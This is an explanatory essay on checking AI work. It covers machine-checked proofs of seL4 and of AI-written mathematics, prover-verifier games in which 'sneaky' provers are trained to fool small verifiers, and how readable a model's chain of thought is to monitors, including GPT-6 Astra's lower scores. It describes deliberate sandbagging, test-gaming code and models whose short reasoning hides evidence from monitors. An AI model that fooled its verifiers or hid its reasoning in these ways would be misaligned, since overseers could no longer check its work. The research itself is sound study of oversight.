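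Software has no exact equivalent, because programmers rarely write an informal proof first. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports 200,000 lines of proof for the 7,500 verified lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. For comparison, the group puts the formal proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map, at about 60,000 lines. A kernel's proof contains few deep ideas, but somebody has to write out a huge number of cases.

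### Proofs written by AI

AI systems are well suited to this work because a wrong attempt does no harm: the checker rejects it and the system tries again. Early results on real software were poor. GPT-4 proved about 20% of one set of theorems from the seL4 proof, though nearly 40% of them needed only a one-line proof.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports much better results on a different seL4 benchmark, where its system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems. The system uses a language model trained on unfinished proofs, each paired with its next step. Conventional tools try to repair steps that the proof software rejects and to finish any goals on which the search has stalled.

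The benchmark does not show that AI would now remove three-quarters of the cost of proving seL4, because it counts an easy theorem the same as a hard one and supplies the statements to prove. The original team had to discover which invariants the kernel needed and change the design when one turned out to be false. The possible saving is still large. In 2014 Klein and colleagues estimated that a proved kernel cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, and argued that halving the cost of verification again would make proved software of that size competitive everywhere. Cheaper proofs would also let the team include optimisations that had been too expensive to prove.

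In mathematics, AI has more quickly changed how much work a formal proof takes. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested on a large scale whether AI systems could solve open problems by writing computer-checkable proofs in formal languages such as Lean. They used formal proof because language models make too many mistakes for mathematicians to rely on their informal arguments.

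Two OpenAI publications from 2026 show the difference that machine-checkable proofs make. In February OpenAI released attempts at ten research problems in ordinary mathematical prose. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review. In August OpenAI published solutions by Astra, a model it had not yet released, to ten older problems, this time with Lean proofs. According to Quartz (2026), the manuscript ran to 249 pages, and the Lean files contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks a step left unproved.

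According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on computing for each problem, but noted that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

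On 6 October OpenAI published far more results, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. This time only some had formal proofs. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and promised more, but the press reports give no exact share. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most intensive chat service.

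OpenAI acknowledged that some of the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI promised to correct errors quickly and will keep the earlier versions public. The results came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, and that experts usually need months or years to review a major result.

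OpenAI therefore did not apply the strict rule of releasing only results with Lean proofs. Under that rule, readers would have missed an unknown number of correct theorems, at least until someone formalised them, but also an unknown number of false ones. Publishing a doubtful proof does little harm if readers know its status, because they can wait for the review. A company deciding whether to carry out a risky plan would have more reason to wait for the proof.

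### What a specification leaves out

A proof shows only that a program matches its specification. Klein and colleagues accept that a proved kernel still has every bug in its specification, but they argue that people are more likely to notice mistakes in the abstract specification because it is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts. They also proved that the specification has some desirable properties, for instance that a program cannot change data it has no permission to change. They grant that no proof can show they built the right system, because "right" in that sense is not a formal idea.

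The late-fee function has the same weakness. A proof can guarantee that it charges 25 cents for every day overdue, so a reader who returns a book ten years late will be billed more than $900, as specified. If the librarians wanted a maximum fee, the specification is wrong, and checking the code against it won't reveal the mistake.

Timing is a more serious example. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A spy program can fill part of the cache with its own data and wait while another program runs. If the spy's data is then slow to load, the other program must have used that part of the cache, and the spy has learnt something about what that program was doing without reading any forbidden memory. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) uses this kind of leak to explain why a kernel that protects memory may also need to protect timing.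 The 2014 proof of seL4's confidentiality does not cover leaks through the cache.

A system built from proved parts can also fail as a whole. In her abstract for the seL4 summit, Anjana Rajan argues that a system can be unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as its proof guarantees. The parts may depend on incompatible assumptions about each other, or about the people and machines around them.

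Mathematics avoids most of these problems because the theorem is its own specification. A reader still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original question, but that usually takes much less work than reading the proof. Few plans can be specified so easily. A specification for building a factory would have to list everything the owner, the workers and the neighbours care about, and the proof would also need an accurate model of the ground, the suppliers and the weather. Davidad's proposal depends on people being able to write such specifications.

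Engineers can specify part of a plan more easily than the whole. They might require proof that the factory never exceeds its budget, or that its control software never opens two particular valves at once. The checker can then reject any plan that breaks those rules, however capable the planner is, but a person still has to judge everything the rules leave out.

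## Mathematical solutions trained to be easy to check

Proof checkers work only on formal language, but most plans and arguments are written in ordinary words. A person or a smaller AI model has to judge those, and both make mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a language model loses by learning to write for such a judge.

In one of the grade-school problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Every problem has a single known answer, so a program can mark the model's answers without human help.

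### Accurate solutions that people could not follow

The team first trained a comparison model using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a high reward more likely. They rewarded attempts only for ending in the right answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the text was largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

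To measure the change, the team asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds for each one and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model. The team collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

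### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game other researchers proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, reads a problem and a solution and scores the solution. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that score highly, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect ones that do.

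The team wanted a prover and a verifier that were complete and sound together. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* gives the right answer to problem *x*, and 0 if it does not. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it, and let *h*(*x*) be the helpful prover's solution. Then:

- Completeness: for every *x*, *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
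- Soundness: for every *x*, and every *z* that any prover of the same family could write, if *c*(*x*, *z*) = 0 then *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0.

Real models meet neither condition perfectly, so the team looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that seldom accepts a wrong answer. Under these definitions, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if it reaches 45 through two mistakes that cancel out. The verifier therefore learns to predict whether the final answer is right and gets no direct training in spotting bad steps.

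The prover's reward depends on its role, on whether the answer is right, and on how the solution's score compares with the scores of other solutions it wrote for the same problem in the same role. If *V′* is the solution's score minus the average of that batch, then

reward = *a* × *r* × *V′* if *V′* is above zero, and −1 otherwise.

Here *a* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *r* is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose four helpful solutions score 5, 3, 0 and 0. The average is 2, so their *V′* values are 3, 1, −2 and −2. If the first solution is right and the second is wrong, they earn 3 and −1. The last two earn −1 each, even if both are right. In the sneaky role, the signs change for the first two, so the right answer earns −3 and the wrong one earns 1.

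This formula penalises correct answers that the verifier scores poorly, so the model learns to exclude working methods that the verifier cannot follow. The team also tried a reward that put correctness first, giving the verifier's score to any solution that suited the prover's role and a fixed penalty to every other solution. This worked less well, and the helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in different styles. The team suspected that the verifier could tell them apart by style without checking the mathematics.

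In each round of training, the team first trains a fresh copy of the small model, the verifier, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then train a fresh copy of the prover against that verifier, and stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. Only the collected solutions carry over between rounds, so each new verifier learns from the tricks that worked on earlier ones.

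In OpenAI's examples, the type of error changes between rounds. In round 1, the sneaky solution to the problem about Shawna's father sets up the problem correctly but states that 5 times 9 is 36. By round 3, all the arithmetic is right, but the solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three and gives the father's age as 75. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that scored well.

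### The size of the tax

The helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round. Contractors judged its later solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they found them as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learnt from mathematics written by people. But according to OpenAI, training for correctness alone raised accuracy twice as much. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. If both statements are right, the original model solved about 40% of the problems.

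Whether legibility training is worth losing 20 percentage points of accuracy depends on how much it improves checking. Suppose judges are wrong about 10% of legible solutions and 20% of illegible ones, roughly the doubling that OpenAI reported. Out of 1,000 solutions from the legible model, 600 are right and 400 are wrong, and the judges accept 540 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 from the correctness-only model, 800 are right and 200 are wrong, and the judges accept 640 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. With these assumed error rates, the training isn't worthwhile, because the judges accept just as many wrong solutions and 100 fewer right ones.

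Legibility training is more valuable if a model might produce solutions designed to mislead the judge, which the correctness-only model was not trained to do. The evidence that it protects people from such solutions is weak. In a pilot study, ten contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over successive rounds, even though the small verifier was becoming harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this study had design flaws. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

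Kirchner and colleagues say the figure of 20 points may also be too high, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Pressure to write for the verifier therefore also restricted how it could reason. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more readable, though they knew of no principled point to stop. The 20-point figure also comes from only one set of fairly easy problems.

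### How weak the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier, which they measured by the computing power used in its initial training. The results were much the same with verifiers from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's size.

When the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable and produced a weak prover that wrote badly. One of its solutions to the problem about Shawna's father contains repeated promises to define some useful concepts and the conclusion that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from one round to the next.

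The team suggests other explanations for both failures, though it could not rule out poor settings as the cause. A very small verifier may be unable to check the work, and one that closely resembles the prover may make mistakes that the sneaky prover can easily predict. If these explanations are right, the gap in ability between prover and verifier must be neither too narrow nor too wide. Developers can adjust that gap by choosing the verifier's size, but they have no such control when people oversee the model.

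Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The team trained separate sneaky provers to attack verifiers from different rounds, using three kinds of reward. After the initial round, none of these provers beat a verifier a hundredth of their size within 8,000 training steps. Provers trained with two of the three rewards could still beat a verifier a thousandth of their size until round 4. These attacks cover only a small part of what a capable model might try, so they are evidence that the verifiers improved but don't show that the verifiers were sound.

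The theoretical paper *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) explains why soundness is hard to learn from examples. A verifier trained on a sample of reasoning can correctly judge more reasoning of the same kind, but this guarantee fails once an author starts editing proofs in response to the verifier's decisions. The paper also describes a stronger verifier that rejects all faulty reasoning by accepting only proofs that follow a certain gold standard. This verifier excludes more valid proofs, because it rejects any that are written another way.

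### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested reducing the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem in whatever way worked best and another turn its rough working into a readable solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only to get right answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the solution for a small verifier to check.

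The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, as before.

Kim and Lee changed the definition of completeness to suit this arrangement. Under the earlier definition, a prover that gets a single problem wrong is incomplete, however clear its other solutions are. Their definition only requires the verifier to accept solutions whose answers are right. A system can therefore be wrong on many problems and still be fully checkable, as long as the verifier rejects its wrong answers. They prove that in an idealised version of their game, the players have no reason to change their strategies if and only if the translator is faithful and its solutions are checkable in this sense.

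They tested four models on 1,024 problems from an enlarged set of grade-school mathematics:

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

Translation changed the total by about one problem, and the translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, so on these figures the tax has disappeared. However, the close agreement mostly shows that the faithful translator can copy an answer, because its instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer. Tests need to measure whether the rest of the text makes the answer easier to check.

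Kim and Lee did not test that with people. They report that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. They also report that the faithful translations became shorter and better organised. But in their own example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out that 42 books went out yesterday and 126 today, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same steps but answers 126. A reader who relied on the written steps would have little reason to prefer the right solution, and might well choose the wrong one.

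The comparison with the older method is also weak. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, checkable training kept about half of the possible gain in accuracy. In Kim and Lee's version it kept about a quarter, raising accuracy from 9.6% to 22.3%, compared with 57.0% for the solver. Kim and Lee used different models, instructions and training methods, and they stopped the older method's training after four rounds because it had stalled. Their prover also had to write for the verifier from its first word, whereas the translator was given the solver's finished working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the tax. A fairer test would let the older method's prover reason in private before writing its solution.

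Their models were small and old. The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion. The verifier was about a fifth of the translator's size, which makes this a much milder test than Kirchner and colleagues' thousandfold gap in computing power, although parameter count and computing power are different measures.

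If translation does work, the solver can use any method that gets the right answer, but the developer has to pay for a second model to write a second text. Scan involves a similar trade-off in a chip. Kim and Lee's translator is as large as their solver, so a translation as long as the original would add at least 100% to the computing for each answer. By the measure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, that is a tax of at least 100%, even though accuracy is unchanged. The developer could reduce the tax by translating only the answers that someone intends to check.

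A scan chain reads out the bits that the chip actually stored, whereas a translator writes a new argument for an existing answer. The solver may have reached that answer by a lucky guess, and a sound translation would hide this. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish between explaining how a model reasoned and letting someone verify its solution. Verifying the solution is enough for an arithmetic problem. But an overseer choosing between two factory plans might also want to know why the AI system preferred one of them, and would have to find out another way, such as by monitoring the system's own reasoning.

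Translation also recovers the performance lost by excluding hard-to-check solutions only if a checkable argument exists. Every correct answer to a grade-school math problem has a short one. But a planner might choose good plans in the way AlphaFold predicts protein structures, without any argument that could be translated.

Other experiments suggest that models and people need different texts. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of written reasoning about which events happened at the same time. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a larger model. But the 100 people who rated the texts found that raw reasoning the hardest to follow. They gave it 3.46 out of 5 for how easy each step was to follow, compared with 4.54 for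 summaries of it and 4.84 for short explanations that a program assembled from the relevant facts. The ratings measure only how clear the texts seemed, and a text that seems clear can still contain mistakes that readers miss.

However, accuracy and legibility may not have to conflict. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write solutions that a smaller model could use. During training, the smaller model was given the first part of a solution, cut off at a random point, and asked to finish it. The larger model earned an extra reward if the smaller one reached the right answer. After training, the larger model solved 92.0% of a standard set of grade-school problems, compared with 89.4% for a model trained only for correctness, and 77.0% of a set of harder competition problems, compared with 76.2%.

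This looks like a small negative tax. Training this way also took about 2.5 times fewer steps to match the correctness-only model's accuracy on the harder set, although each step required running the smaller model as well. But the smaller model only had to continue the solutions and never had to reject any, so Lee and colleagues measured something closer to helpfulness than to soundness. A solution that leads a weaker reader smoothly to the right answer may use the same style as one that leads it to a wrong answer.

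### Plans with no answer key

Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers to train both the prover and the verifier, and Kim and Lee also gave the known answers to the sneaky translator. A plan for a factory has no known correct answer. The nearest substitute is a record of how past plans turned out, but results may take years, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training a model on problems with known answers in the hope that it will also write clearly about other subjects, but they did not test this.

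Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used marks from experts instead of an answer key because their problems asked for proofs, which have no final number to compare. Mathematicians gave each sample proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The team trained a verifier to predict these marks and list each proof's faults, then rewarded a proof-writing model according to the verifier's marks.

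A verifier rewarded only for the accuracy of its marks could invent faults in a bad proof and still be rewarded. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the faults the verifier listed were real and justified the mark. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the marks stayed equally accurate. In the last two rounds of training, repeated automatic checks replaced the human markers entirely.

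Mathematicians gave the finished model's proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The model reached that score by keeping a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, checking each proof 64 times, and revising the pool for up to 16 rounds. The checking added a lot of computation, but it made the proofs better.

Shao and colleagues' result is encouraging for subjects where experts can recognise a good argument without already knowing the answer. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so the result does not show that a weaker judge can check a stronger author. Planners also lack mathematicians' agreement about what counts as a complete argument. Two experienced managers might give the same factory plan very different marks, and a verifier trained on those marks would learn their disagreements as well as their judgement.

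A judge who lacks the relevant facts may be unable to check even a clearly written argument. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studied this with 12 openly available models that write out their reasoning. The study gave two much smaller models the opening part of each solution, at many lengths, and measured how often the smaller models went on to reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the smaller models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so a strong model's reasoning can also be helpful.

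Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge complete solutions, some of which contained a planted error. In mathematics, the more an author's reasoning had helped the smaller models, the easier its solutions were to check. A small judge caught more of the errors in them and raised fewer false alarms (the correlation between how much the reasoning had helped and the share of the judge's warnings that were justified was 0.90). On logic puzzles from law school admission tests, the judge raised fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. On graduate-level science questions, the benefit disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the solutions. They think this is because a judge can recheck a calculation from what is on the page but cannot work out a fact about chemistry that it never learnt.

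These are correlations among models that nobody had trained to be legible, and no people took part. They still suggest which parts of a plan would benefit from this kind of training. A judge can check a factory's budget or the order of its construction work much as it checks a sum. The claim that the ground will bear the factory's weight is more like the science questions, and clearer writing alone won't settle it. The planner could attach a survey or the name of an engineer to ask, but the judge would need the time and skill to follow up.

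## Reasoning that a monitor can read

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it can sometimes show why a model prefers one plan to another. A second model, the monitor, can read it and look for signs of trouble.

A model's chain of thought works like an observation point in a chip, which lets a tester read a wire deep in the logic. Without the chain of thought, an overseer sees only the model's answers and actions, such as the commands it runs.

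Chip designers add observation points on purpose, but developers trained models to write a chain of thought because it leads to better answers, not so that monitors could read it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, point out that standard training rewards right answers and the required format, but does not directly reward reasoning that a monitor can use. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why the text is still informative. Training favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a rewarded answer, so the text tends to include steps that matter. Training also doesn't penalise the model for anything it writes in the chain of thought.

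Neither reason is a guarantee, because a model does a lot of computing that never appears as text. Readable reasoning can be lost or become misleading, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for developers to track it. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning, and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models did well on both ratings, even on difficult benchmarks.

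### How researchers score monitorability

In an OpenAI study, Guan and colleagues examined whether a monitor can correctly answer a question about what a model did. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Their 13 evaluations cover 24 environments, or task settings.

Some evaluations change one thing in the model's input, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. The rest concern something researchers can measure in the output, such as whether a program passes its tests without doing what it was meant to do.

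The score multiplies two rates:

score = TPR × TNR.

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property. The true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears a case that doesn't. Suppose a model used a hint in 100 answers and ignored it in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the answers that used the hint and clears 90 of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

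A monitor's true positive rate on hinted questions needs a correction, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one taken from Guan and colleagues. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of those 60 points, or two-thirds of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags two-thirds of them gets a true positive rate of 1, and one that flags half gets 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75.

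The researchers calculate the true negative rate by multiplying the rates without and with the hint, then taking the square root. If those rates are 95% and 90%, the result is 0.92, and the monitor's final score is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69. The correction also raises the score of a monitor that guesses. In this example, a coin flip would score 0.375, and it could score up to 0.5 if the hint had a weaker effect. A score of 0.4 on such a test may therefore be little evidence that a monitor does better than guessing.

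### What the reasoning adds

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, but scores were very low on one test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

Access to the reasoning matters more for some faults than for others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the reasoning. But a model's deliberately poor work could look just like an honest mistake. A factory plan that opens the wrong valve is dangerous whatever the planner's reasons, but a plan that picks a mediocre supplier may not show whether the choice was deliberate or a misjudgement.

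Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitors also improved when they used more compute for their own reasoning, and the extra compute helped more when they could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. A developer can therefore improve monitoring by using more compute for either the model's reasoning or the monitor's.

OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the new reasoning that the question prompted. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply to the follow-up question and not the reasoning behind it. The extra computation is needed only for answers that someone wants to inspect. OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it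 tried only a few kinds of question.

### The monitorability tax

A developer can often reach the same level of capability with a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller model that reasons at length. The large model does more computing for each token (a short piece of text), so more of its thinking can happen where no monitor can read it. To test how this affects monitorability, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the amount of computing used in initial training by up to a factor of about 100. It then gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models with equal scores on standard tests.

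A smaller model at high effort could match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing to produce its answers. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax."

As a made-up example, suppose a large model uses ten units of compute per token and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, for a total of 10,000 units. A smaller model uses one unit per token but needs 15,000 tokens to get the same score, for a total of 15,000 units. The smaller model's tax is 50% by Leike's measure of extra inference compute.

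The developer could instead use those 15,000 units to run the large model, which would then write 1,500 tokens and probably score a little higher than the smaller model. OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" to mean this difference in capability at equal computing, and describes it as a small loss in exchange for much better monitorability.

This comparison leaves out waiting time and the cost of training. The smaller model in the example writes 15 times as many tokens, which could keep a customer waiting, and OpenAI did not take that delay into account. But a smaller model costs less to train, although a firm that has already trained the large one can't recover that money.

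OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the results. One middle-sized model was noticeably out of line with the others. The capability tests were close to what the models had trained on, so the tax could differ for a task such as planning a factory.

Substituting a smaller model that reasons longer works best when the large model would run at low effort. If a customer needs the best a large model can do at full effort, a smaller model may not be able to match it with any amount of reasoning. Insisting on the smaller model would then sacrifice capability that extra computing could not restore, which is a cost of exclusion.

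### What models gain during training

Monitorability also depends on how developers train a model. In two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. So training aimed only at better answers made the models easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues tested how far this gain extends, using two small models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

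They trained copies of each model on different material and measured how well a monitor could detect the influence of hints and similar cues. Averaged over the two models, the best score in the first 300 training steps was 0.06 to 0.17 above the starting score. Over the next 500 steps, the change from that early peak ranged from -0.04 to +0.09. Taking the best of several early scores probably exaggerates the early gain, because some will be high by chance.

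The training material made a large difference. Science problems gave the smallest early gain, and exercises in following precise instructions gave the largest. But training on instruction exercises alone made the smaller model much worse at other tasks. Adding them to the other material raised the 4-billion-parameter model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.63. Training on the other material first and then on instructions for 600 steps gave 0.64, which was hardly better and required a longer training run.

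Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depended on their written reasoning by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checking whether the final answer changed with it. This resembles the controllability that scan provides. Versions of the larger model that were easier to monitor usually passed this test more often, but the link was less consistent in the smaller model.

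Harder problems made the models more difficult to monitor. Models trained on problems that the smaller model rarely solved had an average monitorability score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for those trained on easy problems. Monitorability also fell when the test problems were harder. This is discouraging for complicated plans, where an overseer most needs help.

### Pressure for shorter reasoning

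Every token of reasoning takes computing time, so developers have good reason to train models to write less. Experiments have given mixed results on whether such training makes monitoring worse, although OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor suggests that it would.

Xiong and colleagues varied the maximum response length during training. Raising the limit from 4,096 tokens to 8,192 lowered the smaller model's average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29, although its performance improved slightly. A tighter limit during training can therefore both reduce computation and make a model easier to monitor, at least in one small model trained on mathematics. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, which came from letting finished models reason for longer.

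Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested shorter reasoning more directly. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three methods to shorten the reasoning. A fixed cut-off stops the response after a set number of tokens and gives no reward if the model has not reached the right answer by then. A target length, stated in the prompt, reduces the reward if the model writes more or less. A relative reward favours correct answers that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

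They then tested the models on quite different tasks. In one, a model advised a user whose opinions it could see or infer, and a monitor had to detect whether those opinions had influenced the advice. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Shorter reasoning can still mention what the user thinks, since that often takes only one sentence.

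The other task used medical questions with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. For most of the trained models, the score fell by 0.1 or less, but with the tightest target, 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how long the reasoning still was. One model kept longer reasoning than another, but the first scored 0.49 and the other 0.83, because training had compressed the first model's reasoning much further. A developer therefore can't choose one safe length for every model.

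Some trained models also became easier to mislead. Before training, one model gave a wrong answer 25 percentage points more often when a remark about common diagnoses suggested it. After training with the relative reward, the difference was 39 points. A monitor might still notice the influence, but it would have more wrong answers to catch.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, which they define by how well the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, someone who has read a model's reasoning about one patient's risk of diabetes tries to predict its answer for a similar patient. If *a* is the observer's accuracy without the reasoning and *b* the accuracy with it, then

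faithfulness = (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

For one model, reading the reasoning raised accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%, which is 30% of the possible improvement. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting, but some large cuts in length did no harm:

| Model | Training method | Cut in reasoning length | Faithfulness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Relative reward | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
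| Qwen3-8B | Fixed cut-off | 42% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Fixed cut-off | 29% | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Relative reward | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B | Target length | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |

Most of the losses came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. If a model answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next, no account of its reasoning can make its answers fully predictable.

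A developer can use these results to estimate the cost of keeping the longer reasoning. If training can cut reasoning by 70% without losing accuracy, a developer who doesn't use it pays for 3.3 times as many reasoning tokens, an extra cost of about 230%. But if a 65% cut does no harm to monitoring, the developer can make that cut and give up only the last five percentage points of savings to keep the reasoning monitorable. The models were small, and none of the tests involved long tasks with many actions. In preliminary trials, even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete such tasks reliably enough to test.

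### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its most capable released model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra had produced the ten proofs that OpenAI published in August. The system card gives results from the evaluations by Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

When the monitor could read only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths. When the monitor could see only actions and final outputs, Astra scored higher. When the monitor had access to everything, as in OpenAI's own monitoring of Astra, Astra again scored lower at most lengths.

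OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning that often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. At medium effort, where its reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, it scored lower in almost every environment.

In several environments, the gap largely closed when Astra reasoned for longer. A customer could therefore recover some monitorability by running Astra at higher effort and paying for the extra tokens, which is another form of monitorability tax. But with longer reasoning, Astra still scored lower on a test of destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion.

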